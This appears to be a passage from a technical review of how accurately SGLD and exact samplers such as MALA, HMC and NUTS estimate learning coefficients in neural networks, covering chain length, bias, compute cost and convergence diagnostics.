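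If nβ is 1,000 and the loss on the line is exactly θ₁ to the power in question, nβL reaches 1 at a distance from the origin of about 0.25 at depth 1, 0.80 at depth 2 and 1.3 at depth 5. A chain in a flat direction typically moves about 0.32 in 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵. This is far enough to reach the rise in the loss at depth 1 but not at greater depths, where the errors become large. The distances are only rough, because they depend on the dataset's size and on constants in the loss.

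A Metropolis step would probably not have helped much. At depth 1, with nβ = 1,000, the step-size bias in the steepest direction is at most about 1%. Removing it would have lowered the estimate slightly, moving it further from the correct value. At greater depths the loss near the origin is even flatter, so MALA would have accepted nearly every proposal and moved as slowly as SGLD. In the three runs that failed, MALA would have rejected the bad steps instead of producing numerical errors, but it could then have become stuck. Running the chains for longer is more promising, although at depth 5 the Gaussian pull would make the average too low even with a perfect sampler.

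### Deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters

Deep linear networks are the largest models with known learning coefficients, and SGLD does much better on them. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 such networks, with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. They drew the weights from a standard normal distribution, then reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices to make the networks more degenerate. They tuned SGLD once for each range of sizes. The estimates were close to the theoretical values across all sizes, whether w* was the true parameter or the result of training.

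Some chains diverged, and the largest networks had the fewest completed runs, partly because computing resources were limited. Lau and colleagues also calculated how often MALA would have accepted the SGLD steps. The average acceptance rate varied considerably between networks of similar size, with a tail of low values, so a step size that suited most networks in a size range was too large for a few.

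The theoretical values come from a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 for the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest local coefficient among all the global minima. Lau and colleagues instead estimated the local coefficient at one randomly chosen minimum. They expected it to be close to the global coefficient but could not be certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula gives only a lower bound on the correct value.

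The earlier two-input network, with loss w₃²(w₁² + w₂²) and a global learning coefficient of 1/2, shows that the local and global coefficients can differ greatly. At a minimum where both incoming weights are zero and the outgoing weight w₃ is 1, the loss nearby is approximately w₁² + w₂², so the local coefficient is 1. An estimate of 1/2 there would match the formula for the global coefficient but be half the correct value. A chain that is too short also gives a low estimate, so comparing the estimate with the global coefficient can hide this error.

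Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed minima whose local coefficient they could calculate. They used special minima, which are the most degenerate in each network and where Aoyagi's formula is exact, and generic minima, which are arbitrary and usually less degenerate. Calculating the coefficient at a generic minimum requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, so these tests stopped at about 10,000 parameters, while tests at special minima went up to 100 million. Each test used 100 networks, a million examples, minibatches of 500, γ = 1 and one chain of 50,000 steps, of which the first 90% were discarded.

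SGLD was accurate at generic minima, but at special minima its estimates were consistently too low and more scattered. Increasing the step size did not improve them much and caused more chains to fail.

A short chain is a plausible cause here as well, though the experiments did not test this explanation. Every layer in these networks has the same width d. If the true function has rank r, the loss at a special minimum rises quadratically in r(2d − r) directions, which together contribute r(2d − r)/2 to λ. The rest of λ comes from directions in which the loss is flatter than a quadratic. For example, with two layers, d = 20 and r = 10, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 187.5, of which the quadratic directions contribute 150. A chain that has settled in the quadratic directions but not in the flatter ones would return a value between 150 and 187.5. With r = 0 there are no quadratic directions, so all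 of λ comes from the flatter ones.

### How sensitive the estimates are to the step size

Hitchcock and Hoogland also varied the step size for SGLD and four other stochastic-gradient samplers. For special minima in networks with about 10 million parameters, every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. But a significant fraction of SGLD's chains diverged at the step sizes where it was most accurate.

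An average error of zero at one step size can also be a coincidence, because the upward error from a large step can cancel the downward error from a short chain. A Metropolis test would remove only the upward error, so MALA could give a less accurate estimate than SGLD at the same step size and chain length, even though it is the better sampler in the long run. If the estimate falls below a known value after a switch to MALA, the cause may be a short chain rather than a mistake in the new code.

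Two of the other samplers, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, adjust each parameter's step size according to its recent gradients. They gave accurate results over a wider range of step sizes and with less scatter. Their advantage was clear in networks with 1 million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and less clear at 100,000. RMSPropSGLD was easier to tune than AdamSGLD because too large a step made its estimates absurdly high and caused large spikes in its loss values, whereas AdamSGLD deteriorated more gradually, without obvious warning.

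These results suggest that differences in scale between parameters caused much of SGLD's trouble. A diagonal mass matrix addresses the same problem in MALA and HMC, so it is worth using one before judging how well either sampler performs on a network.

But both adaptive samplers consistently overestimated λ at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. In their code, the step size depends on gradients from the current part of the chain, so the samplers would not sample the target exactly without a correction, even with very small steps. MALA does not have this problem if its mass matrix stays fixed after the warm-up. The two remaining samplers, which use momentum, performed best across special and generic minima in the small networks.

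For many applications, it is enough to know whether λ is higher at one point in training than at another, so Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often the estimates ranked pairs of networks correctly. In the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD ranked them reliably over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also ranked the networks correctly at step sizes too small for accurate values, so a short chain can be good enough for a comparison even when its λ̂ is wrong.

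### How far the chains travel

The chain lengths in these studies let us calculate how much of the target each chain could have explored. In a direction where the loss is perfectly flat, each Langevin step adds noise with variance ε, so after T steps the chain has spread by about √(Tε) if the Gaussian pull is negligible. In the long run the pull limits the spread to 1/√γ, which is 1 in all the studies below.

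The last two columns are calculations from the published settings, not results from the studies. The final column gives the number of steps the variance in a flat direction would need to reach 95% of its long-run value.

| Model | Step size ε | Steps T | Spread √(Tε) | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter networks, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.32 | 300,000 |
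| Linear networks, 1,000 to 10,000 parameters, Lau and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 0.07 | 6 million |
| Linear networks, 100,000 parameters | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 0.07 | 30 million |
| Linear networks, 1 million parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.05 | 60 million |
| Linear networks, 10 to 100 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.03 | 150 million |

None of these chains came close to equilibrium in flat directions. Weights in the linear networks had a typical size of 1, and the chains could change a weight by only about 0.03 to 0.07 in a flat direction. Lau and colleagues also estimated λ for ResNet18, an image classifier, with chains of 2,000 to 3,000 steps. At their step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the spread of a weight in a flat direction after 3,000 steps is about 0.02.

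A perfectly flat direction contributes nothing to λ̂, so failing to explore it does no harm by itself. The trouble comes from directions that are nearly flat, or that become steeper further away. Consider a quadratic loss with 200 parameters and the settings for the linear networks with 1 million parameters. In 100 directions the curvature of the loss is 1. In the other 100 it is so small that nβ times the curvature is 1. The results would be:

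| | Steep directions | Shallow directions | Total λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD or MALA after 50,000 steps | 50 | 0.1 | 50.1 |
| Exact sampler run to convergence | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| True learning coefficient | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The first row leaves out SGLD's minibatch bias, which would be very small if the labels had no noise. The difference between the first two rows comes entirely from the length of the chain. The difference between the last two rows is the underestimate caused by the Gaussian pull.

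The usual diagnostics would not reveal this shortfall. The Metropolis test depends on the energy error of each step, which is practically zero in a shallow direction. MALA's acceptance rate would be as high after 50,000 steps as after 50 million. The loss would also look settled. During the last 10% of the run, the shallow directions would raise nβ times the loss by about 0.01, which would be invisible in a plot because random variation from the steep directions would have a standard deviation of about 7.

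Short chains may work so well on linear networks partly because of the type of degeneracy these networks have. Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi observed in 2024 that their learning coefficients are always half the local codimension, which is the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. At a smooth point of this set, the loss rises quadratically in all those directions. A chain can then estimate the coefficient correctly by exploring a very small region, provided that the loss is steep enough in those directions for the chain to settle within the run.

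Other models can have a learning coefficient lower than half the codimension. For the one-parameter loss w⁴, half the codimension is 1/2 but λ is 1/4. The difference is more extreme for the polynomial networks, where half the codimension at the origin is 1 but λ falls to 3/124. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that linear networks do not show the full range of degeneracy for this reason. SGLD's accuracy on linear networks with 100 million parameters is therefore limited evidence about nonlinear networks of any size.

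### Effective support

An exact sampler run to convergence would explore a wider region than these SGLD chains did, so its estimate could differ even if SGLD had no step-size or minibatch bias. Exploring a wider region does not always improve the estimate.

The cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂² is a counterexample, because an unconverged chain gives a more accurate local estimate there than a perfect sampler. At the minimum w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1, with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a perfect sampler returns 0.403 instead of the local value of 1/2 because it also reaches the crossing. A full-data Langevin chain with ε = 10⁻⁵ that starts at this minimum settles across the arm within a few hundred steps. After 10,000 steps it has moved only about 0.3 along the arm and has usually not reached the crossing, so it returns about 0.50.

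Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the closely related open problem of why SGLD often gives good estimates for deep linear networks, even though the standard theory does not cover these networks. They suspect the explanation lies in the chain's "effective support", meaning the region it actually explores, and they consider what determines this region a central question.

The calculation above gives part of the answer. In steep directions, the posterior limits how far the chain moves from w*. In flat directions, the limit is the smaller of √(Tε) and 1/√γ. In every study in the table, √(Tε) was smaller, so the step size and chain length determined how local the estimate was, even though all the studies set γ for that purpose. This may also help explain why SGLD diverges less often on linear networks than the theory suggests, since a chain that stays near w* does not reach the distant regions where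 the gradient grows too fast.

A converged sampler would explore a region about as wide as a short chain does if γ were 1/(Tε), which is 10 for the two-parameter networks and between 200 and 1,000 for the linear ones, rather than the nominal 1. The match is approximate, but much closer than at γ = 1. With Tε = 0.005, a direction where nβ times the curvature is 200 contributes 0.32 to the estimate at the end of a short chain, compared with 0.25 in a converged chain with γ = 200 and 0.50 in one with γ = 1.

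Any report of an SGLD estimate should include the number of steps along with γ and β, because changing the number of steps can change the quantity that the chain measures. If MALA or HMC gives a different value at the same γ, the cause may be SGLD's bias, or the two chains may have explored regions of different sizes.

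## Full-data cost and the model sizes that can be reached

An exact sampler is only useful if its chain can settle in the computing time available. MALA, HMC and NUTS process the whole dataset at every step, so a natural measure of cost is the number of examples they process for each independent draw:

examples per draw = n × gradients per draw.

For SGLD, the minibatch size b takes the place of n.

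### Cost per step and cost per draw

With n = 100,000, one MALA step processes as many examples as 3,125 SGLD steps with minibatches of 32. A NUTS iteration with ten doublings, the default limit in Stan, needs up to 1,023 gradients. At that maximum, it processes 102 million examples, as many as 3.2 million SGLD steps.

Comparing samplers by a single step can mislead because some need far fewer steps than others. In the earlier quadratic example with γ = 1, MALA took about 17,000 steps to produce one independent value in the flattest direction, and HMC took about 146. The number of steps SGLD needs depends on how much bias one accepts. The table below allows a bias of 5% in the sharpest direction and assumes that only a few directions are steep. Its figures come from the variance formulas for a quadratic, not from an experiment.

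| Sampler | Steps per draw | Examples per step | Examples per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALA | 17,000 | 100,000 | 1.7 billion |
| HMC | 146 | 100,000 | 15 million |
| SGLD, labels as noisy as the model assumes | 24 million | 32 | 760 million |
| SGLD, labels without noise | 93,000 | 32 | 3 million |

With noisy labels, SGLD needs about 50 times as many examples as HMC. Larger minibatches don't reduce this total, because each step uses more examples but can be proportionally larger. If r is the accepted bias as a fraction of the correct value, SGLD needs about 1/(4r·log n) times as many examples as MALA. At n = 100,000, the two methods need the same number of examples for a bias of about 2%, and SGLD needs twice as many for a bias of 1%. Without label noise, SGLD needs a fifth as many examples as HMC.

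In practice, SGLD appears to need much less computation than this because people run it for far fewer steps. The chains that Hitchcock and Hoogland ran on linear networks processed 25 million examples each, which is enough for only 25 MALA steps on their dataset of a million examples. As the last section showed, chains of this length do not reach equilibrium in flat directions.

Total computation also depends on the number of draws. When m = 1, nβ times the excess loss has a variance of about λ, so N independent draws estimate λ with a relative standard error of 1/√(λN). Reaching an error of 5% takes 800 draws when λ = 1/2 but only four when λ = 100, though four would be too few to tell whether the chain has settled. Needing fewer draws partly offsets the extra computation per draw in larger models.

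If λ = 100, HMC in the example could reach an error of 1% with 100 draws, or about 15,000 passes over the data. Computing a gradient for a fully connected network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per example. With a million parameters and 100,000 examples, the run would take about 15 minutes on a processor that sustains ten trillion operations per second. These sizes would therefore not rule out HMC if real networks were as easy to sample as this quadratic, but they are usually much harder.

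### Why the test needs every example

The acceptance probability depends on nβ·(L_n(w') − L_n(w)), a sum over the whole dataset. For MALA and HMC, the acceptance test adds almost no computation, because the program already computes the loss when computing the gradient. For SGLD with a batch of 32 and a dataset of 100,000, the same test would require each step to process all 100,000 examples.

Why not estimate the difference from a minibatch? Suppose the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. In one steep direction, with labels as noisy as the model assumes,

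σ² = εκ·nβ/b.

At εκ = 1 and b = 32, σ is about 16, while the quantity being estimated is usually of order 1. The errors do not average out over many steps, because the acceptance probability is not a linear function of the estimate. When the true energy error is small, a noisy test responds to only part of it, so it removes only part of the step-size bias.

A correction exists for normal noise of known variance. The physicists David Ceperley and Mark Dewing showed in 1999 that subtracting σ²/2 from the estimated log ratio restores detailed balance exactly. The cost is a lower acceptance rate, which for a proposal with no true energy error is 2Φ(−σ/2):

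| Noise σ | Step-size bias removed without the correction | Acceptance rate with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 80% |
| 1 | 69% | 62% |
| 2 | 50% | 32% |
| 5 | 27% | 1% |
| 16 | 9% | practically 0 |

Reducing σ to 1 takes about 8,700 examples if there is one steep direction and εκ = 1. More steep directions require more examples. With 100 steep directions, and the smaller step that MALA then needs, it takes about 500,000 examples, five times the size of the dataset.

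*Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Teh, Thiery and Vollmer, 2014) mentions two methods from 2014, by Korattikara and colleagues and by Bardenet and colleagues, that run the acceptance test on a subset of the data. Such methods draw the random number for the test first, then add examples until the decision is clear at a chosen error rate. They save the most computation when proposals are obviously good or bad. A well-tuned sampler produces many borderline proposals, which need most of the data, and each wrong decision reintroduces some bias.

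Another approach is to take many minibatch steps and then run one test on the full data, as AMAGOLD does (Zhang, Cooper and De Sa, 2020). *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) describes AMAGOLD as asymptotically exact. But gradient noise accumulates between tests, so σ² is T times as large after T Langevin steps as after one. To keep σ below 2 with minibatches of 32 and noisy labels, the total of εκ over all T steps must stay below 0.015, whereas a single MALA step can use εκ = 1. Delaying the test therefore helps only if the gradient noise is low or the steps build up momentum, as in AMAGOLD. With momentum, the distance travelled grows in proportion to T, while σ grows only as √T.

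Limited numerical precision can also make the test unreliable, because the test depends on a small difference between two large totals. If the total loss is 100,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.008 apart, which is harmless. At 100 million they are 8 apart, enough to distort the decision. Izmailov and colleagues found that sampling at low temperatures required double precision, which their main hardware did not support. Computing the difference for each example and then summing reduces the problem.

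### Convergence rates and the first few passes

Teh and colleagues proved that SGLD converges to the correct averages if its step size decreases toward zero slowly enough. The best schedule makes the step size proportional to m^(−1/3) after m steps, and the error then also falls as m^(−1/3). For MALA, the error falls as m^(−1/2). SGLD's slower rate comes from the shrinking steps, not from the minibatch noise. (The abstract gives m^(−1/3) as the rate for the mean squared error, but in the paper's simulations the squared error falls as m^(−2/3), which agrees with a rate of m^(−1/3) for the error itself.)

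These rates compare steps, and SGLD takes many more steps per pass over the data. Suppose SGLD's error is C_S·m^(−1/3) and MALA's is C_M·m^(−1/2). MALA then becomes more accurate after

(n/b)²·(C_M/C_S)^6

passes over the data. If n/b = 3,125 and the constants are equal, this takes almost ten million passes. If SGLD's constant is ten times larger, it takes about ten. The sixth power makes the rates nearly useless for choosing a sampler unless one also knows the constants, which depend on the gradient noise and the shape of the posterior.

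Teh and colleagues compared the two samplers on a logistic regression with three parameters and 1,000 examples. SGLD used minibatches of 30, and both chains started at the mode of the posterior. Teh and colleagues estimated the posterior variance of one coefficient, which, like the average loss, depends on how far the chain spreads. SGLD was more accurate during the first few passes. However, they chose its step sizes by measuring the error over 512 runs per setting, which someone estimating an unknown λ cannot do.

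For the reasons given earlier, neither rate is guaranteed for a singular posterior. People normally estimate λ with a fixed step size, and SGLD's error then stops falling once it reaches the bias.

### Small networks

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Wei, Murfet and colleagues estimated global learning coefficients for a network with 21 parameters and 1,000 examples. They sampled the posterior at several values of β and estimated λ as the slope of the average total loss against 1/β. Their sampler was probably NUTS, since they cite Hoffman and Gelman's paper. They call Markov chain Monte Carlo the gold standard for this task but say it does not scale to large networks.

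For the most complex of the three true functions used by Wei and colleagues, counting dimensions gives λ = 8 if the loss is quadratic across the set of minima, but their estimate was less than a tenth of that. They concluded that the loss is not quadratic there. The average loss varied linearly with 1/β, as the theory predicts, but poor exploration by the sampler could also have lowered the slope, and there was no exact value to check the estimate against.

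*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) used two samplers on a network with 18 parameters. It sampled the ordinary posterior with NUTS to find which arrangement of weights dominated at each sample size. The most probable arrangement changed from a pentagon to a hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the 600 that theory predicted. But it estimated λ from 500 Langevin steps with full-data gradients, ε = 0.001 and no accept-reject test. Some of the estimates were negative at highly degenerate points.

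Adding a Metropolis test to those 500 steps would have added almost no computation, because each step already used all the data. The model would also make a good test case for an exact sampler, because the theoretical local learning coefficient is 7 for its pentagon and 8.5 for its hexagon, and a NUTS run on 18 parameters takes little compute.

Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, measured how long HMC and MALA take to reach equilibrium. Their network had 50 inputs, ten ReLU units and one output, for a total of 521 parameters, and was trained on 2,084 examples. In the runs that reached equilibrium, HMC took 130 seconds on average and MALA took 2,700. They did not estimate λ, but HMC being about twenty times faster is direct evidence that long trajectories help on a neural network.

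A repeat of the experiment used 72 datasets, with a limit of five and a half hours per run. Fewer runs reached equilibrium as the noise level assumed in the posterior was lowered, although the network and the number of examples stayed the same. These runs started away from the true weights, whereas a chain that estimates a local learning coefficient starts at w* and does not have to find the right region first. Such a chain would probably fail less often.

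### The physics-informed network

The largest network in this group with an exact-sampler estimate of λ is in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026). The network is trained to satisfy the heat equation. The residual is the amount by which it fails to do so, and the loss is the mean squared residual. Barajas-Solano ran two NUTS chains for each estimate, with γ = 1 and the residual evaluated at 256 fixed points. The estimate was about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random initialisation tested. With 256 points, even 1,023 gradients process only about 262,000 examples.

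The size of the network is unclear. The paper gives 20,601 parameters for two hidden layers of 50 units. With two inputs and one output, such a network has 2,751 parameters, but three hidden layers of 100 units would give exactly 20,601.

Barajas-Solano interprets λ̂ = 9.5 as a sign of a very flat minimum because it is tiny compared with the model's 20,601 parameters. This comparison exaggerates the flatness. In a quadratic approximation, 256 data points can constrain at most 256 directions, and each contributes at most 1/2, so λ̂ could not exceed 128. The estimate is still far below that limit.

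The posterior was also very broad. At n = 256, nβ is only 46, so an estimate of 9.5 means that a typical draw had a root-mean-square residual of about 0.64, compared with 0.004 for one of the trained networks. The estimate therefore describes the loss at errors about 150 times larger than that network's.

In a more encouraging check, Barajas-Solano reduced the assumed standard deviation of the residuals from 1 to 0.1, which has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying nβ by 100. The estimates rose only slightly, as they should if they measure a scaling exponent. At 0.01 the estimates were often negative, which means that the chains had reached parameters with a lower loss than w*.

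Such an estimate may not be very local. With γ = 1, each parameter varies with a standard deviation of 1 in a flat direction. Over d parameters, this gives a typical distance from w* of about √(d/γ), which is 143 for 20,601 parameters and 52 for 2,751. If the trained weights kept roughly the scale of a common initialisation, the larger network's parameter vector would have a length of about 17. A draw at equilibrium would then be about eight times as far from w* as w* is from the origin.

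In a network of this size, an SGLD chain run as briefly as those in the linear-network studies would stay within a distance of about 10 from w*. Keeping an exact sampler equally close would require γ = 206. At nβ = 46, a direction would then need a curvature above 4.5 to contribute half of its full 1/2 to the estimate. With 256 points, γ can keep the chain near w* or let the loss determine how far it moves in most directions, but probably not both. With 100,000 points, the same γ would lower the curvature threshold to 0.024.

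### HMC on a large cluster

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran full-data HMC on networks far larger than those in the other studies here. They studied the posteriors of ordinary image and text classifiers and did not estimate λ. Their image classifier was a 20-layer residual network, a design with about 270,000 parameters, and they used 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They replaced ReLU units with smooth ones, which raised the acceptance rate.

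Each draw took 70,248 leapfrog steps, which meant processing 2.9 billion images in about an hour on 512 of Google's TPUv3 processors. Three chains of 290 draws each, including warm-up, needed more than 60 million passes over the data. A text classifier needed 24,836 steps and 105 seconds per draw.

The leapfrog step size was 10⁻⁵, while the prior let each weight vary by about 0.45. In a test over 50 iterations, the average acceptance probability was 72% at this step size, 46% at five times this size and 22% at ten times. The trajectory on the real network took 500 times as many steps as the roughly 140 it would have taken if the largest curvature of the loss had been 1, as in the quadratic example.

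Predictions from different chains agreed well, with 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passing a standard convergence check, but some individual weights failed it badly. The agreement in predictions is moderately encouraging for estimating λ, because the average loss depends on the weights only through the predictions. It does not guarantee that the loss itself had converged.

Under the settings used for λ, β = 1/log n widens the steep directions by a factor of about 3.3, which allows a larger step, and γ = 1 widens the flat directions from 0.45 to 1, which requires a longer trajectory. This network would then need about 48,000 leapfrog steps per draw. With γ = 100, a draw would take about 4,800 steps, or four minutes on the same cluster, and 100 draws would take seven hours. These estimates are rough because the region around one trained minimum may be easier or harder to sample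 than the whole posterior.

Newer samplers may need fewer gradients. Microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo also uses full-data gradients, but it moves at a fixed speed, so the gradient changes only the direction of motion. Emanuel Sommer and colleagues reported in 2025 that an ensemble method based on it sampled Bayesian neural networks up to ten times faster than methods based on NUTS. The ensemble method has no accept-reject test, so its step-size bias remains. Jakob Robnik and colleagues published a Metropolis-adjusted microcanonical sampler the same year.

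### Where feasibility ends

| Study | Parameters | Examples | Sampler | Hardware or time | Exact-sampler estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions* | 18 | hundreds | NUTS | — | no |
| Wei and colleagues | 21 | 1,000 | probably NUTS | — | yes, global |
| Piccioli and colleagues, synthetic data | 521 | 2,084 | HMC, MALA | 130 s and 2,700 s to settle | no |
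| Furman and Lau | about 850 | 100 to 100,000 | MALA | CPU | yes |
| Piccioli and colleagues, handwritten digits | about 9,500 | MNIST dataset | HMC, MALA | about 500 s to level off | no |
| Barajas-Solano | 20,601 stated | 256 | NUTS | — | yes |
| Izmailov and colleagues | about 270,000 | 40,960 | HMC | 512 TPUv3, 1 hour per draw | no |

For networks with up to about 1,000 parameters and a few thousand examples, an exact sampler is practical on ordinary hardware. It is still realistic up to about 10,000 parameters, although the digit classifier run in the table had only levelled off, which does not prove that it had reached equilibrium. At a few hundred thousand parameters, one estimate could occupy a large cluster for hours or days. Furman and Lau ran only SGLD on their linear networks with up to 100 million parameters because they considered full-gradient methods too slow at that size.

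The number of examples is the easiest of these limits to avoid. The compute HMC needs per draw grows roughly as n^1.5, because a larger dataset makes each gradient take more compute and also narrows the steep directions. In the quadratic example, using a random subset of 2,000 examples would reduce the compute per draw almost 300-fold. The estimator error due to random variation in the dataset would increase by only about 23%, since it depends on log n. But the Gaussian pull would matter more, and a direction with curvature 0.01 would contribute 0.36 instead of 0.49. The network would also need further training on the subset, because w* would no longer be a minimum of the subset's loss and λ̂ could come out negative.

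The computation for each gradient grows in proportion to the number of parameters d, but by the earlier scaling results HMC's step shrinks only as d^(−1/4), and a larger λ reduces the number of draws needed. The more serious problem is that the typical distance from w* grows as √d, so a larger network needs a stronger pull toward w* to keep the estimate local.

For HMC and NUTS, the shape of the posterior usually limits which models can be sampled. It accounts for the factor of 500 in the image classifier, and it stopped more of the 521-parameter runs from reaching equilibrium as the assumed noise fell. Even with only two parameters, the cross-shaped posterior can trap a sampler. A short pilot run from w* is therefore the best way to find out whether a given network can be sampled. It shows how small the step must be and how many full-data gradients are needed between independent values of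 the loss. Multiplying that number of gradients by n and by the number of draws gives the number of per-example gradients the full run needs, provided the pilot has also reached the narrow regions of the posterior.

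## Checking an SGLD estimate with an exact sampler

An exact sampler can help check an SGLD estimate even when the network is too large for MALA or NUTS. MALA's acceptance probability can test individual SGLD steps on the large network, and full MALA or NUTS runs on a smaller version can show how much SGLD's settings distort the estimate. The acceptance probability needs far less computation, so it makes sense to start with that check.

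### MALA's acceptance probability as a gauge

SGLD takes every step it proposes, so it has no acceptance rate. Coullon, South and Nemeth (2021) note that the usual ways of tuning a sampler by its acceptance rate therefore do not work for stochastic-gradient methods. Lau and colleagues get around this by calculating how likely MALA would have been to accept an SGLD step, and then taking the step regardless. For a step from w to w', this probability is

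a = min( 1, exp( U(w) − U(w') + |w' − w + (ε/2)∇U(w)|²/(2ε) − |w − w' + (ε/2)∇U(w')|²/(2ε) ) ).

The recommended step size gives an average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95, with the probability calculated on about one step in twenty. If the average is too low, the step size should be smaller.

The appendix of their preprint contains several mistakes that matter to anyone who copies its formulas:

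- It inverts the ratio of the target densities.
- It gives log π the wrong sign and leaves out the Gaussian pull.
- Its proposal density assumes noise with variance 2ε, while its SGLD update adds noise with variance ε.
- It advises increasing the step size when acceptance is too low, which is the reverse of the correct advice.

The inverted ratio and the wrong sign cancel in the target densities, but the wrong sign remains in the proposal densities and makes the gradient step point uphill. On a quadratic with 100 equally steep directions and εκ = 0.01, the printed formulas give an average of about 0.67 instead of the correct 0.999. A reader who followed the printed advice would then increase a step size that was already small enough. Lau and colleagues published a conference version in 2025, and readers who use it should compare its formulas with the one above.

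Timaeus, a research organisation that maintains the devinterp library for estimating λ, has published code for the gauge with the correct ratio, sign and step size. The code multiplies the loss by its "temperature" setting, which must equal nβ if the loss is an average over examples. It compares consecutive draws, so it gives the wrong answer if the sampler takes several steps between draws.

A more serious problem arises if the two losses come from different minibatches. With 100,000 examples, minibatches of 500 and labels as noisy as the model assumes, the two values of nβL differ randomly by about 390. The calculated acceptance probability is then nearly always 0 or 1, and its average is about 0.5 whatever the step size. Both losses and both gradients should come from the full dataset. Doing this at one step in twenty would take about twenty times as much computation as SGLD, but a hundred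 measurements spread over the run are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.01.

### What a high reading leaves open

Even when calculated correctly, the gauge changes little with minibatch noise. The table below shows this for a quadratic with 100 equally steep directions, where the correct estimate is 50, using the same dataset and minibatch sizes. The figures come from the variance formulas, not from an experiment.

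| εκ | Gauge, full-data gradient | λ̂ | Gauge, minibatches of 500 | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 50.1 | 0.999 | 52.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.992 | 50.5 | 0.991 | 59.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 51.3 | 0.957 | 73.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 55.6 | 0.68 | 152.1 |

At εκ = 0.1, SGLD with minibatches has a gauge reading just above the recommended range, but its estimate λ̂ is 47% too high. The gauge depends on how much the full-data gradient changes over one step, and minibatch noise affects that change only by spreading the chain out. A simple test for minibatch bias is to repeat the SGLD run with minibatches four times as large. If λ̂ falls noticeably, the original estimate was too high.

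The number of steep directions also matters. With ten steep directions instead of 100, a reading between 0.9 and 0.95 is consistent with a step-size bias of roughly 8% to 13%, even with full-data gradients. With 10,000, it is consistent with a bias of only about 1%.

A chain can also accept every proposal while barely moving. Course notes from McGill University show this with MALA on a one-parameter target. The acceptance rate was very high at step sizes of both 0.01 and 0.1, but successive draws at 0.01 were so similar that they contained little information. An SGLD chain behaves the same way in a shallow direction. A low acceptance rate is therefore a good reason to reduce the step size, but a high one does not show that the estimate is right.

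### Building a replica and running several chains

The next step is to build a smaller model that MALA or NUTS can sample to convergence. It should have the same loss function, type of architecture, β and γ as the original, and a similar amount of label noise. It needs its own training run so that w* is a minimum of its own loss.

The minibatch size should shrink in proportion to the dataset. If the original uses minibatches of 500 from 100,000 examples, a replica with 5,000 examples should use minibatches of 25. Keeping them at 500 would make the minibatch bias twenty times smaller and could hide the problem the replica is meant to detect.

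SGLD code may not set β to 1/log n, so it is worth reading the value from the code. For example, the sample program in devinterp's *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability* sets nβ directly to 30. It also returns a separate estimate and loss series for each chain, which the checks below require.

At least four exact chains should start from different places. If they all start at w*, they can agree because none has gone far. One way to find starting points is to run a chain at a smaller β, where the valleys are wider, and take positions from it that are far apart. Each exact chain then needs its own warm-up at the correct β.

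**R-hat** measures whether the chains agree. Suppose that each chain has N draws of some quantity, such as the loss. Let W be the average variance within a chain and B the variance of the chain averages. Then

R̂ = √( (N − 1)/N + B/W ).

If all the chains sample the same distribution, B is small and R̂ is close to 1. Aki Vehtari and colleagues recommended a limit of 1.01 in 2021. Splitting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains also reveals slow drift.

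**Effective sample size** is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise average. If ρ_k is the correlation between draws k iterations apart, it is

ESS = N / (1 + 2·Σρ_k).

The standard error of λ̂ is the standard deviation of nβL_n divided by √ESS. If λ̂ is about 75 and m = 1, an ESS of 400 gives a standard error of about 0.4.

The energy diagnostic, which Michael Betancourt proposed in 2016, applies to HMC and NUTS. The total energy H changes noticeably only when the sampler draws a new momentum. If the posterior covers a much wider range of energies than one new momentum can cross, the chain explores that range slowly. The diagnostic is the average squared change in H between iterations, divided by the variance of H. Values below about 0.3 suggest that the chain has this problem.

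### When none of the chains enters the narrow region

All three diagnostics use only the chains' draws. One contributor to the Stan forum discussion *Models where Stan outperforms Nutpie/Walnuts* warns that R̂ and ESS can look good when a sampler mixes well in only part of the posterior. In a funnel, a sampler can mix well only in the neck if its step is too small, or only in the mouth if its step is too large.

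On the cross-shaped posterior with nβ = 1,000, four HMC chains that start near the centre with h = 0.1 would all give about 0.317 instead of 0.390. R̂ would be close to 1, and a longer run would raise the ESS without correcting the estimate.

Starting one chain in an arm helps only if R̂ is calculated for the right quantity. If the fourth chain starts at w₁ = 0.022, w₂ = 1 and never moves, its value of nβL is 0.48. This is near the other chains' average, so R̂ for the loss is only about 1.015. R̂ for the squared distance from w* is about 10, so it is worth calculating both. R̂ for individual weights is less useful, because a weight can have opposite signs in two chains in opposite arms that still give the same λ̂.

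The energy diagnostic works well on Neal's funnel but not on the cross. If HMC has settled and accepts nearly every proposal, the diagnostic is approximately

d / ( Var(U) + d/2 ).

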